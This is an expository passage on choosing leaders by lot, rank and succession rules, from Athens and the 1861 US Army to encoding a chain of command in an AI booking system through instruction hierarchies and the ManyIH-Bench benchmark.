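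The Athenian lot was meant to stop rich families from monopolising office, but *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece* (Demont, 2010) argues that it began as an aristocratic and religious practice, which the democracy then opened to more people. Even a fair draw doesn't prevent corruption if a small group controls who enters it. Aristotle reports that Athens used to divide some of the offices filled by lot among the demes, its local districts, and that the demes sold them, so the city moved the draw to the larger tribes.

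Rome combined voting and lots differently. Voters elected the senior magistrates, who then drew lots for their provinces. A province was an area of responsibility that often came with an army and a war, so the lot in effect assigned military commands. *Sorting out the Lot in Republican Rome* (Rosenstein, 1995) examines the practice. Most obviously, the lot prevented two ambitious men of equal rank from quarrelling over the more glorious command. It also had religious weight. According to *Public Office in Early Rome* (BMCR, 1999), a review of a book by Roberta Stewart, Stewart sees the public lot as a sign of divine permission that helped to shape the Roman magistracies.

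Rome also began to fix the terms of the draw in advance. A law of 123 BC required the Senate to name the consuls' provinces before the election, so that it couldn't tailor them to whoever won. The consuls still drew lots for the provinces, regardless of which man was better suited to which war, though both had at least won an election.

Venice used the most elaborate system to choose its doge, or head of state, from 1268 until the republic ended in 1797. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2020) describes the system's ten rounds. The Great Council drew 30 of its members by lot and then cut them by lot to nine. Those nine elected 40 people, each of whom needed seven votes. The 40 were cut by lot to 12, who elected 25. The 25 were cut by lot to nine, who elected 45. The 45 were cut by lot to 11, who elected the final 41. A candidate needed 25 of the 41 votes to become doge.

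Molinari thinks the design was meant to stop a family or clique from installing its own candidate and taking permanent control. By a rough calculation, a faction with 30% of the Great Council has only about a 0.4% chance of getting the seven of the first nine electors it needs to dictate their choices, but about a 54% chance of getting the three it needs to block someone else's. Bribery is also harder when the briber doesn't know whom to bribe until the draw. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, similarly found that the procedure gave minorities some opportunities, made popular candidates more likely to win and offered some resistance to the corruption of voters.

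Venice used lots only in choosing the electors, who then voted for the doge. A company worried about favoritism could similarly choose by lot the panel that appoints the commander, and let the panel judge the candidates on merit.

### Drawing a person or drawing a decision

Another argument for lots, besides equality and preventing corruption, is theoretical and concerns honesty. Suppose a lorry can leave now, at five o'clock or tomorrow. The director wants it to leave now, the supervisor prefers five o'clock, and the manager prefers tomorrow, then five o'clock, then now. If each votes for their favourite and the system breaks ties by lot, every option has a one-in-three chance. But if the manager pretends to prefer five o'clock, it wins by two votes to one. Say that tomorrow is worth 1 to her, five o'clock $u$ and now 0. She gets $(1+u)/3$ on average if she votes honestly and $u$ if she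 lies, so she does better by lying whenever $u$ is above one half.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if people rank the options, at least three outcomes are possible and chance plays no part, the only method that never rewards people for lying about their preferences is a dictatorship. Under a dictatorship, one fixed person always gets her first choice.

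In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) asked whether lotteries could stop people from gaining by misreporting their rankings. He considered every method that turns people's rankings into a probability for each option, assuming that nobody is indifferent between two options. A method is strategy-proof if no one can ever get a lottery she likes better by misreporting her ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof method is a random mixture of schemes that are each either unilateral, meaning only one person's ballot counts, or duple, meaning only two of the options can ever win.

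The company could use slips of paper for both kinds. It could put the three ballots in a hat, draw one and follow its first choice. No one gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its owner gets whatever she put first. Or the company could draw two of the options from the hat and hold a majority vote between them, which also gives no one a reason to lie. The flaw in the second method is that it can exclude an option everyone prefers. If all three people want the lorry to leave at five o'clock, there is still a one-in-three chance that the company draws the other two options.

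To rule out such results, Gibbard added the condition that an option never wins if everyone prefers some other option to it. With at least three options, only the first method survives. The organisation must draw one person, with chances fixed beforehand, and give that person her first choice. Theorists call this random dictatorship. If everyone is equally likely to be drawn, the probability of each option is

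$$P(x)=\frac{\text{number of people who rank } x \text{ first}}{\text{number of people}}$$

Gibbard considered all such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions, and he concluded that ensuring honesty means giving up too much. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, is more positive, because a random dictatorship with equal chances is fair in a way that a fixed one isn't, and economists use it to share out objects among people. But he also shows that when there are only two options, it can satisfy fewer people on average than a majority vote. If two people want the lorry to leave and one wants it held, a majority vote satisfies two thirds of them, while random dictatorship satisfies five ninths on average and overrules the majority a third of the time.

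If the person drawn doesn't care when the lorry leaves, someone else has to choose. The usual extension, which Brandt describes, is to put everyone in a random order. The first person keeps the options she likes best, the second keeps his favourites among those, and so on. This chain of command still gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but a different lottery might suit some people better and nobody worse. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension can rule out this problem and also give nobody a reason to lie.

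*Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013) notes that choosing the outcome itself by lot is perfectly strategy-proof, but this is only because the ballots have no effect. A draw between "hold" and "send" gives each a 50% chance even if everyone wants to send the lorry. Choosing the commander by lot at least produces a decision that one person wanted and thought about.

Drawing a commander by lot for a month also differs from what Gibbard studied, because chance acts only once and the person drawn then settles every dispute that month. The others have no reason to misreport their wishes before the draw, but afterwards they have strong reason to flatter the commander or mislead her about the stock count.

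### AI systems that learn from several people

Some AI systems work out what people want by watching what they do. In the theory of assistance games, a machine helps a person while still uncertain about her goals. Because the machine is designed to advance those goals, she has good reason to show it what they are. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to a machine that watches several principals, estimates what each one values and tries to maximise the total. Each person then has a motive to mislead it. The paper uses two of Gibbard's other theorems to show that his conclusion carries over when the demonstrations matter little in themselves, so that no acceptable method of learning from several people gives all of them a reason to be honest.

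The cheating is quite simple. Suppose the booking system learns how long to hold lorries by averaging what the manager and the director do. The manager wants 30 minutes, and the director has been holding lorries for ten. The manager should hold them for 50, which brings the average to 30. In general, with $N$ people, someone who wants the average to be $t$ should demonstrate

$$x = N t - \sum_{\text{others}} x_j$$

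Fickinger and colleagues tried a more complex version on a simulated five-by-six grid, where a system learned from two people's routes. The simulated cheat did best by taking the route she preferred when she had one partner, but did better by taking one that misrepresented her preferences when she had another partner with different tastes.

A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), proposed a remedy that needs no lot. People lie less when they have to live with the results of what they demonstrate. In the vote about the lorry, suppose the manager had to put up with one delivery under whichever option she voted for. Lying would then benefit her only if $u$ were above 0.8, instead of 0.5. Across all possible preferences in a vote of this kind, the share that makes lying worthwhile falls from one third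 to one ninth, and it falls to zero if the direct consequences matter enough to people.

Their real example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was repeating racist remarks within a day. They suggest that Tay would have been fine if it had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive messages. By the same reasoning, the booking system should learn from departures that the manager had to deal with, not from wishes typed into a settings page. A company with a commander avoids much of this problem because, when people disagree, the system follows her order instead of an average that someone could distort.

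### Experiments with randomly chosen leaders

The best-known experiments on randomly chosen leaders are in *Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (1998), by the psychologist Alexander Haslam and colleagues. Small groups did a survival task, in which they imagined being stranded and ranked items by how useful they would be. In the first experiment, groups with a randomly chosen leader did better than groups whose leader was chosen systematically. The second experiment repeated this result. Groups with random leaders also did better than groups with no leader, and their followers stuck more closely to the group's decision. In the third, people who hadn't taken part failed to predict the results. The researchers suggest that leaders who win a selection process may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of being a team.

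The formal selection method was rather easy for the lot to beat. It used a leadership questionnaire that relied on self-ratings, according to *How You Select the Leader Matters* (2011), a summary by a management blogger. Such a questionnaire may mainly pick out people who think highly of themselves, so the result is weak evidence about a test in which candidates have to find wrong loads. A lecturer's summary, *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance, what can we learn of leadership?*, adds that the "random" leaders were those who came first in alphabetical order. This hardly matters in a laboratory, but in a company it would keep the same person in charge. Marsh (2008), in an undergraduate thesis, *Perceived Random Leader Selection in Work Groups*, cites a 2004 study by Henningsen and colleagues as further support.

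Berger and colleagues asked instead whether choosing leaders by lot makes them behave better. They put 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave each student 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups the top scorer became leader, in another third the leader was drawn by lot from the top three, and in the rest the leader was drawn by lot from all six. The leader then divided money between herself and the other five. Two of her options were selfish. One gave her 270 units and the others 130 each, and the second gave her 370 and the others 10 each. The researchers counted leaders as overconfident if they had overestimated their own scores.

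Their results imply these numbers of selfish choices:

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Berger and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the lot among the top three cut overconfident leaders' selfish choices from 39% to 12%. They argue that winning a contest confirms overconfident people's high opinion of themselves, while winning a draw doesn't. But the other leaders chose selfishly more often under the lot, and the totals barely differ. The researchers treat this increase as outside their theory and leave it to later work. It is essential for a company, which is affected by all its commanders' choices and usually doesn't know which of them are overconfident.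 Berger and colleagues cite evidence that chief executives are more narcissistic than students, which might make the first column more relevant to senior posts.

Drawing lots also produced somewhat less able leaders. Top scorers answered almost seven more questions correctly than their followers did, while leaders drawn by lot from the top three answered only about 3.5 more.

### Random promotion

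Computer simulations have led to a stronger claim, that companies might do well to promote people at random. Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo (2009), in *The Peter Principle Revisited*, modelled a company with 160 posts on six levels. Each simulated employee had an age and a competence score from 1 to 10. Employees left at 60 or if their score was below 4, and someone from the level below replaced them. The company's efficiency was the sum of everyone's scores, with more weight for higher posts.

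The results depend on what happens to people's competence when they move up. Under the "common sense" assumption, they keep their old score, give or take one point. Under the "Peter" assumption, named after the Peter principle, the new job is so different that they get a fresh random score. After 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs, efficiency had changed as follows:

| Whom the company promotes | Common sense | Peter |
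|---|---|---|
| The best | +9% | −10% |
| The worst | −5% | +12% |
| Someone at random | +2% | +1% |

The surprising results in the Peter column follow from the random score each worker gets after a promotion. Everyone is equally good on average in the new job, so the choice of whom to promote only affects the level below. The company therefore does better by promoting its worst worker and keeping its best one in a job she does well.

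Pluchino and colleagues recommend random promotion, or a random mix of the best and the worst, for companies that don't know which assumption holds. Random promotion avoids a loss under either assumption, but it isn't the best strategy in either column. Its results are exactly halfway between those of promoting the best and promoting the worst, so whatever probability a company gives to the Peter assumption, one of those two strategies is at least as good on average. If $q$ is that probability, promoting the best gains $9-19q$ per cent on average and random promotion gains $2-q$, so promoting the best gains more when $q$ is below about 39%.

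The model also leaves out the extra effort people make in the hope of promotion. A company that promoted at random would lose that incentive, and one that promoted the worst would reward people for doing badly. Real careers probably fall between the two assumptions. The economist Edward Lazear argued in 2004 that a good record is part skill and part luck, and that only the skill carries over to the new job.

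The simulation applies even less to a command post that someone holds alongside her usual work. If the supervisor keeps making bookings while she commands the system, the company doesn't lose her work at the level below. Choosing the best candidate then does no harm, even if Peter was entirely right.

### What a lot costs

The price of a lot is the ability that a good test would have found. The formula for choosing by rank also works for a test, with $r$ as the test's correlation with true ability. For five candidates, the top scorer's average advantage over a full draw is about $1.16\,r$ standard deviations. The table gives the gains in the same units:

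| Method | Weak test ($r=0.2$) | Good test ($r=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Draw from the top two | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Draw from the top three | 0.11 | 0.33 |

If candidates typically differ by about five percentage points in how often they judge a doubtful load correctly, a full draw leads to 3.5 more mistakes per hundred such loads than choosing by the good test, and a little over one more than choosing by the weak test. A company might gladly accept that smaller increase to avoid a month of lobbying.

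Choosing by lot throws away information about the candidates, and the loss can be large or trivial depending on the test it replaces. Two things tend to make the loss smaller than it looks. First, a test becomes less accurate when candidates can influence the assessor, so less is lost by using a lot if favoritism has already lowered the test's accuracy, $r$, from 0.6 to 0.2. Second, the candidates who remain after the company removes the unqualified are more alike, so choosing the best of them matters less. But where a good test exists and mistakes are dangerous, drawing from all the qualified candidates is hard to defend, and the Athenians didn't choose their generals by lot.

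Drawing lots is also riskier than rotation, even though both give the same result on average. Over a full cycle, rotation gives the company each of the five candidates in turn, while a single draw may leave it with the weakest for the whole year.

Another objection is that nobody vouched for the winner. If a board appoints a manager who turns out badly, the staff can ask the board why it chose her, but after a draw the board can blame the lottery. That excuse is weak, because the board decided who went into the draw. Since anyone in the pool may win, the board should include only people it would accept in command, which is in some ways a stricter standard than finding one good candidate.

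Athens took the same view. It examined people before they took office, including those chosen by lot, and Aristotle describes ten auditors, also chosen by lot, to whom everyone who had held office had to submit accounts. For the booking system, the company could have one named person sign the list of eligible candidates and another run the draw, so that a bad appointment can be traced to somebody's decision.

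## Combining the rules and planning for succession

Most organisations that rank people use more than one rule, because a single rule tends to leave some candidates tied or to put a plainly unsuitable person first. One way to combine rules is a cascade, a list in which each rule breaks only the ties left by the one before. In August 1861, the US Army issued regulations with a cascade that ended in a lottery.

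### The Army's rule of 1861

Article II of the War Department's *Revised Regulations for the Army of the United States, 1861* lists the grades from lieutenant general down to corporal and orders people within each grade by the date of their commission or appointment. Under paragraph 5, if two officers in the same regiment had commissions of the same date, the one appointed first was senior. If they were in different regiments, the Army first compared the rank each held in actual service when appointed, and then any former rank and service in the Army or Marine Corps. Men who had never served drew lots.

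Suppose two captains in different regiments both had commissions dated 14 May 1861. If one was a serving lieutenant when he was appointed and the other was a civilian, the lieutenant was senior. If both were civilians but one had fought in Mexico as a sergeant, the former sergeant was senior. If neither had ever served, a lottery decided. The result could matter, because when different corps met on a march, the highest-ranking line officer present normally commanded them all.

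The rule is probably older than the war, because the Confederate States Army's *Army Regulations*, which the South adapted from the US regulations of 1857, contain the same lottery.

Chance came last partly because a draw settles every tie, so any rule placed after it would never apply. The earlier steps also gave each officer a reason to accept the result, since a veteran would have resented losing a draw to a man with no service. Only among the men with no service did the Army have nothing to compare. The regulations required a board of officers to examine the health, character, attainments and general fitness of any civilian who sought a commission, so the lottery could at worst put one acceptable beginner above another.

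The paragraph allows a lottery only among people without earlier service, so it doesn't settle a tie between two veterans with identical records. Such ties must have been rare, but a company writing its own cascade should make sure that the last step covers everyone.

The Army and Navy now compare officers on more criteria before breaking a tie arbitrarily. According to RAND's *Active Duty List (ADL) and Reserve Active Status List (RASL)*, the Army breaks ties in date of rank by earlier grades and service, then by birth date, and finally by the alphabetical order of names. In the Navy, many new ensigns receive the same date of rank each spring. *Get in Line*, an article on naval seniority, explains that class ranking breaks most of these ties, so a graduate with a perfect grade average starts as the most senior. The Navy also uses birth date and alphabetical order last.

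Breaking ties alphabetically takes no effort and needs none of the precautions that make a draw checkable. But an officer called Adams will beat one called Young every time they tie, whereas Young would win about half of those ties if each were settled by a fresh draw. The alphabet is therefore a poor substitute for chance if the reason for using chance is that two people have an equal claim.

### Small differences in a cascade

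In a cascade, the first difference between two people settles their order, and later steps are ignored. One day's seniority can therefore outweigh 20 years of skill. Broad categories at the early steps reduce this problem because they leave more ties for the later steps to settle. If a company compares grades instead of exact salaries, for example, experience will decide more cases.

It is tempting to go further and treat any two test scores within the margin of error as tied. This works well for two candidates but can fail for three. Suppose the margin is ten points and the company breaks ties by length of service:

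| Candidate | Score | Years of service |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 | 1 |
| Ben | 74 | 5 |
| Cal | 68 | 9 |

Ben and Ann are tied on score, so Ben ranks above Ann on service. Cal ranks above Ben for the same reason. But Ann is 12 points ahead of Cal, so Ann ranks above Cal, and nobody comes first. The psychologist Amos Tversky described cycles of this kind in 1969. Fixed bands prevent such cycles. If the company treats everyone in the 80s as equal, everyone in the 70s as equal and so on, Ann comes first. The drawback is that the one-point difference between 79 and 80 can decide who gets the post.

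### Marathon

The Athenians combined their rules differently when they faced a Persian army at Marathon in 490 BC. In *Histories*, Herodotus says the ten generals disagreed about whether to attack, and the deadlock favored those who opposed a battle. Miltiades, who wanted to fight, appealed to the polemarch Callimachus, a magistrate who traditionally commanded the army and whose vote counted the same as a general's. Callimachus cast the eleventh vote, in favor of attacking.

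The generals also took turns presiding, a day at a time. Herodotus reports that those who had voted to fight gave their days to Miltiades, who accepted them but waited for his own day before attacking.

An even number of equals needs a tie-breaker surprisingly often. If each of ten generals were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, they would split five to five with probability

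$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/2^{10}=\frac{252}{1024}\approx 24.6\%$$

An eleventh voter makes a tie impossible as long as everyone votes.

Herodotus adds that the polemarch was "chosen by lot", which would mean that the man with the deciding vote was picked by chance. Historians have good reason to doubt this, because Aristotle says Athens elected its archons (nine chief magistrates, including the polemarch) until three years after the battle, when it began to draw them by lot from 500 candidates chosen by the local districts. Aristotle isn't entirely consistent, though, since in another chapter he says the much earlier lawgiver Solon had archons drawn by lot from candidates chosen by the tribes.

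In *The Battle of Marathon and Modern Scholarship*, the historian P. J. Rhodes (2013) offers two possible explanations. Herodotus may have carelessly applied the practice of a later time, or the Athenians may have elected the nine archons as a group and then drawn lots for the posts, much as Roman magistrates later drew lots for their provinces. In the second case, Callimachus had won an election before he became polemarch by lot.

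Evans, in *Herodotus and Marathon*, doubts that the debate on the battlefield happened. He considers it an artistic device that heightens the drama by making the fate of Greece depend on one man of no great importance. He also argues that one general can't have chosen the day of the battle on a whim, since the polemarch commanded the right wing and must have had a say. Rhodes finds it more plausible that the Athenians argued in the city about whether to march out, although he accepts that the generals may have presided in turn.

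Marathon is therefore weak evidence that a lot produces good commanders, but the story still contains a useful arrangement, in which equals who rotate command give their turns to the person they trust most. If the logistics company's three candidates each command for a week at a time, two of them could give their weeks to the manager. The booking system should then record her as commander for those weeks, so that nobody thinks the orders came from the colleague whose turn it was.

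### Minimum standards first

An organisation can also remove unsuitable people before it ranks anyone. The War Department filled vacancies up to colonel by seniority, "except in case of disability or other incompetency", and those for brigadier and major general by selection. Similarly, the minor duties of a post's food-supply officer went to the most senior lieutenant present who already held the right appointment.

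A minimum standard only helps if it measures something relevant. Athens restricted the draw for archon by property class, and admitted the third of its four classes only in the 450s BC, but wealth shows little about whether someone can do the job. Aristotle complains that around this time Athens had generals with no military experience, who owed their posts to their families, and that expeditions repeatedly lost two or three thousand men. Athenians elected their generals, so voting didn't reliably screen out inexperienced commanders either.

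To see how much a standard can change, suppose the logistics company has a second depot with its own booking system and five candidates to command it. Each candidate's accuracy is the share of doubtful loads they judged correctly in a test.

| Candidate | Grade | Hours on the system | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20 | 0.65 |
| B | 5 | 400 | 0.85 |
| C | 5, with the same date of rank as B | 150 | 0.80 |
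| D | 4 | 900 | 0.90 |
| E | None (contractor) | 2,000 | 0.92 |

The company would choose A by rank, but A gets 35 of every 100 loads wrong. It would choose E by experience, whether it counts hours or accuracy, but E works for another firm and has no place in the company's hierarchy.

The company could instead require a grade and at least 100 hours, and then sort by grade, date of rank and hours, in that order. A drops out for lack of hours and E for lack of a grade. B and C are tied on grade and date of rank, but B has more hours, so the chain of command is B, C, D. The company's choice is now right 85% of the time instead of 65%.

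A commander chosen by lot from those three would also be right 85% of the time on average, though the company might end up with C at 80% or D at 90%. Choosing by lot from all five would average 82.4%. Most of the improvement over rank alone therefore comes from the minimum standard. Once the company has applied that standard, sorting by grade doesn't improve accuracy in this example, but it gives everyone an order they can look up.

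The number of hours is somewhat arbitrary, so it is worth checking how much depends on it. The table keeps the requirement to hold a grade:

| Minimum hours | Who qualifies | Who comes first | Average accuracy under a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | A (0.65) | 0.80 |
| 100 | B, C, D | B (0.85) | 0.85 |
| 200 | B, D | B (0.85) | 0.875 |
| 500 | D | D (0.90) | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | Nobody | Nobody | None |

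B comes first with any minimum from 21 to 400 hours, so the company doesn't need to agree on an exact figure. But a friend of D could argue for 500 hours and make it sound prudent. The company should therefore set the minimum before anyone sees the list of names.

For questions of fact, a majority vote among B, C and D is more accurate than any of the five. If their mistakes are independent, the majority correctly judges whether a load is wrong 94.1% of the time. A commander with ten minutes to spare could sensibly ask the other two before deciding.

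### Giving an expert a grade

The company may not want to lose E, who is more accurate than everyone else. It could give E a grade, as the US Army did for four technology executives in 2025. They became the first members of a Reserve unit called Detachment 201. The four were Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the military software company Palantir; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer.

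They joined as part-time senior advisers, not to command troops, and their rank gave them a recognised place in the hierarchy. But some of them worked for companies that sell, or might sell, to the military. A software supplier's engineer would have the same conflict of interest in the warehouse.

To put E first in the chain of command, the company would have to give E grade 6. If it gave E grade 5 today, the chain would be B, C, E, D, because B and C would have earlier dates of rank. But at grade 6, E would also outrank B in everything else at the depot, including staff discipline and customer contracts, about which E may know nothing.

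The Army of 1861 partly solved this problem with the brevet, a commission that gave an officer a higher rank with limited effect. Under the War Department's rules, brevet rank counted on courts-martial, in temporary detachments that mixed corps, and when the president specially assigned an officer to a command made up of different corps. In a regular command such as a regiment, the officer couldn't use it without a special assignment. The company could similarly give E a grade 6 that applies only to orders for the booking system. This amounts to ranking by experience, but staff who understand grades will immediately know what it means.

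### The ship's master and the pilot

Authority can also be divided by subject. In 1861 an officer of the Army's medical or pay department could command only within that department, although he could give orders to enlisted men. Engineers couldn't take on duties outside their profession unless the president ordered it. This division works well when the subjects are easy to separate, but two people sometimes need authority over the same action.

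Ships have long had an arrangement for this. When a large ship enters a harbour, a local pilot usually comes aboard and directs its course and speed, because the pilot knows the channel and the master may never have seen it. In most waters the master stays in command and can overrule the pilot. The best-known exception is the Panama Canal, where the pilot controls the ship's navigation.

The master's power to overrule is useful only if the master notices that something is wrong. In November 2007 a pilot was directing the container ship *Cosco Busan* through fog when it struck a support of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and spilled more than 50,000 gallons of fuel oil. The National Transportation Safety Board found that prescription drugs had impaired the pilot's thinking. It also blamed the master's weak oversight and the two men's failure to discuss the passage properly before setting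 off.

At the depot, D could act as the pilot and judge doubtful loads while B remains in command. If they make mistakes independently, they will disagree about 22% of loads, and D will be right in 61% of those disagreements. If B overrules D every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. B should accept D's judgement unless B knows something that D doesn't, such as what the customer said on the phone that morning. D should also tell B at the start of each shift which loads look doubtful, because otherwise B will have no basis for overruling anything.

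### When the commander is absent

Callimachus died in the fighting at Marathon. A company's commander is more likely to be unreachable while travelling, but the system still needs a rule for whose orders to follow.

The company should define absence narrowly enough that a colleague can't exploit it. The commander can record leave in advance, but silence is harder to judge because she may have read a question and still be thinking about it. It makes sense to count her as absent only if she hasn't acknowledged an urgent message, sent through two separate channels, within a set time. An acknowledgement could be a single tap and wouldn't commit her to an answer. If she is present but seems confused or ill, colleagues could use something like the airlines' two-challenge rule.

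The next person in the chain shouldn't be the only one to declare the commander absent, because that comes close to self-appointment. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, a president can hand over power in writing, as Joe Biden did for 85 minutes in November 2021 while under anaesthetic. If the president can't or won't do so, the vice-president needs the agreement of a majority of the cabinet, or of another body that Congress has chosen, to take over. A company could similarly require someone outside the chain of command to confirm that the commander is unfit.

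When a commander simply doesn't respond, a timer can transfer command faster than a committee, whose members may have ambitions of their own. People can still manipulate a timer. C could send B an urgent question at three in the morning and take command 20 minutes later. The timer should therefore run only during the commander's shift, and a named deputy should cover the rest of the day.

How long the system should wait depends on what the commander would add. Let $h$ be the chance that she answers in the next minute, $G$ the expected gain if she decides instead of her stand-in, and $c$ the cost of a minute's delay. If $h$ keeps falling as the silence goes on, the system should wait as long as

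$$h\,G>c$$

Suppose a wrong decision about a load costs 4,000 dollars. B is right 85% of the time and C 80%, so $G$ is $0.05\times4{,}000=200$ dollars. If delay costs five dollars a minute, the system should wait while the chance that B answers in the next minute is above 2.5%. If delay costs 100 dollars a minute, that threshold rises to 50% and C should usually take over at once. The company can estimate this chance, $h$, from how quickly B has answered in the past.

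The stand-in need not be the next person in the chain. In 1861, when the chief of a War Department bureau was away, his duties passed to an officer of the same department whom the president had authorized to act for him. The War Department also barred temporary commanders from changing the permanent commander's standing orders without authority from the next higher commander, except in urgent cases. This prevents a deputy from rewriting the rules during a short absence. A permanent successor took over all the post's duties, and the person leaving gave him all the orders in force.

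Sometimes nobody in the chain will answer. If B, C and D are each unreachable 5% of the time, independently, all three will be unreachable only once in 8,000 occasions. But one failure of the phone network could cut off all of them, so the company needs a plan for an empty post. The system could continue with standing orders and routine bookings, and refuse new orders that conflict.

The company still has to decide what happens to the disputed booking, and that choice favors one side. If the system holds a disputed lorry by default, anyone who wants it held benefits from the commander's absence, just as the opponents of battle at Marathon benefited from the deadlock. The default should therefore depend on whether wrongly holding or wrongly releasing that type of load would be worse. A hold is sensible for mislabeled chemicals, but probably not for fresh fish.

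A returning commander should resume at a recorded time, after a briefing like the one in the Incident Command System. The stand-in's orders should remain in force until the commander changes them. The commander may want to return before others think she is fit. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, a president whom others have declared unfit can reclaim power in writing, but the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet have four days to object. If they do, Congress decides. For a booking system, whoever appointed the commander could settle the matter the same day.

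### An afternoon without B

Suppose a lorry at the second depot must reach the ferry terminal, a few minutes away, before check-in closes at 3 p.m. At 2 p.m. the booking system warns that the lorry's load may be wrong. C orders the system to hold the lorry, and D orders it to send the lorry. B is the commander but is on a train and doesn't answer. The company has set a 20-minute limit on waiting for B, because its records show that B rarely replies after that, and its default for this type of load is to hold.

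At 2.20 p.m. the system records B as absent, makes C the temporary commander and tells all three. The lorry stays. D's objection goes on the record, but D can't reverse the order.

If C and D disagree about whether the load is wrong, the company has probably followed the wrong person. Assuming they make mistakes independently, D alone is right 18% of the time and C alone 8%, so D is right in about 69% of their disagreements. B could have avoided this by naming D as stand-in for doubtful loads. There would then have been no reason to wait on a question of fact, since D is more accurate than B. If C and D agree about the load but disagree about whether the customer can wait, these figures don't apply, and C's place in the chain is reason enough to follow C.

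B's earlier instructions could change the result. Suppose B has left a standing order that medical supplies go on the first ferry, and this lorry is carrying bandages. If the company has copied the rule of 1861, C can't override that order without asking whoever appointed B, unless the case is urgent. If C gets no answer and can't show urgency, the lorry leaves, as D wanted, even though D was never in command.

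Now suppose there is no such order, and at 2.40 p.m. B's train comes out of a tunnel. B sees only D's first message and replies, "Send it." The system shouldn't act on this yet, because B doesn't know about C's doubts. It should show B both orders and the reasons for them, and ask B to confirm that B is taking back command. If B confirms at 2.43 and repeats the order, the lorry can still catch the ferry. If the train then enters another tunnel, B's order stands, and C doesn't get command back until another urgent message has gone unanswered for 20 minutes.

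## Writing the ranking into the AI system and testing it

At the second depot, B commands, followed by C and then D, but so far this ranking exists only on paper. The booking system has to apply it when C orders a lorry held and D orders the same lorry sent. The developer can train the model to respect a ranking, the company can write one into the text the model reads, or ordinary software can check each action against the ranking before it takes effect. Most systems combine some of these methods.

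### Levels that the developer trains in

A chat model reads its messages as one long text, in which markers give each message a role, such as system, developer, user or tool. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank these roles by authority. Under this ranking, an instruction in a system message overrides a contradictory one from the user, and the user's instruction overrides anything a tool returns, such as a web page with a command hidden in it.

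OpenAI publishes its own levels of authority in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Developers and users cannot override OpenAI's hard rules, which are at the top two levels, so the model should refuse a user who asks for help making a bomb. Lower policies are defaults, so a user's request to be roasted generally outranks the policy against abuse.

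OpenAI's October 2025 version (2025) has the model obey developers and users except in specific categories of request that call for a refusal or a safer answer. The main changes of August 2026, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about the model's limits, and do not change the levels of the ranking.

In these terms the logistics company is the developer, and B, C and D are all users. The levels rank the company's instructions above D's, but they don't rank B above D. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the early 2025 version, explains that within a level explicit instructions override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones. Following the later instruction works well when one person changes their mind, but with three people at the same level it gives command to whoever wrote last. The U.S. Navy's procedure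 for contradictory orders has the same weakness.

Anthropic also ranks roles in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses in training and treats as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be. The three kinds of principal are Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, although Anthropic doesn't intend a strict hierarchy. If an operator explains how to prioritise several users, Claude should generally follow those instructions. One user may have authority over a project's design, for example, and another over its resources. That would suit a company where the manager decides on departures and the sales director decides on discounts.

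Neither developer can know who B is, so the company has to supply the names. The natural place for them is the message the company writes as developer or operator, because "follow B over C" then outranks instructions from B, C or D. A company could instead train its own copy of a model on its chain of command, but it would have to repeat the training whenever someone left.

### Privilege levels in the prompt

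A privilege level is a label on an instruction showing how much authority the instruction carries. In the scheme proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the software around the model wraps each order in a numbered tag, so B's orders get 1, C's get 2 and D's get 3. A rule at the top requires the model to follow as many instructions as possible, to prefer the lower number in a conflict, and to prefer the later instruction if the numbers are equal. They also tried scores where the higher number wins. With scores, a company can place a newcomer between people scored 61 and 82 without renumbering anyone.

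The benchmark ManyIH-Bench (April 2026) has 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model writes a short program under style instructions that contradict each other, such as indenting with two spaces, four spaces or tabs. These instructions have up to 12 priority levels. The other 426 tasks are assignments for 46 real AI agents, with contradictory constraints at up to seven priority levels. A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that should take precedence and, in the programming tasks, the program also works. Of the 13 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, even though OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with only two levels.

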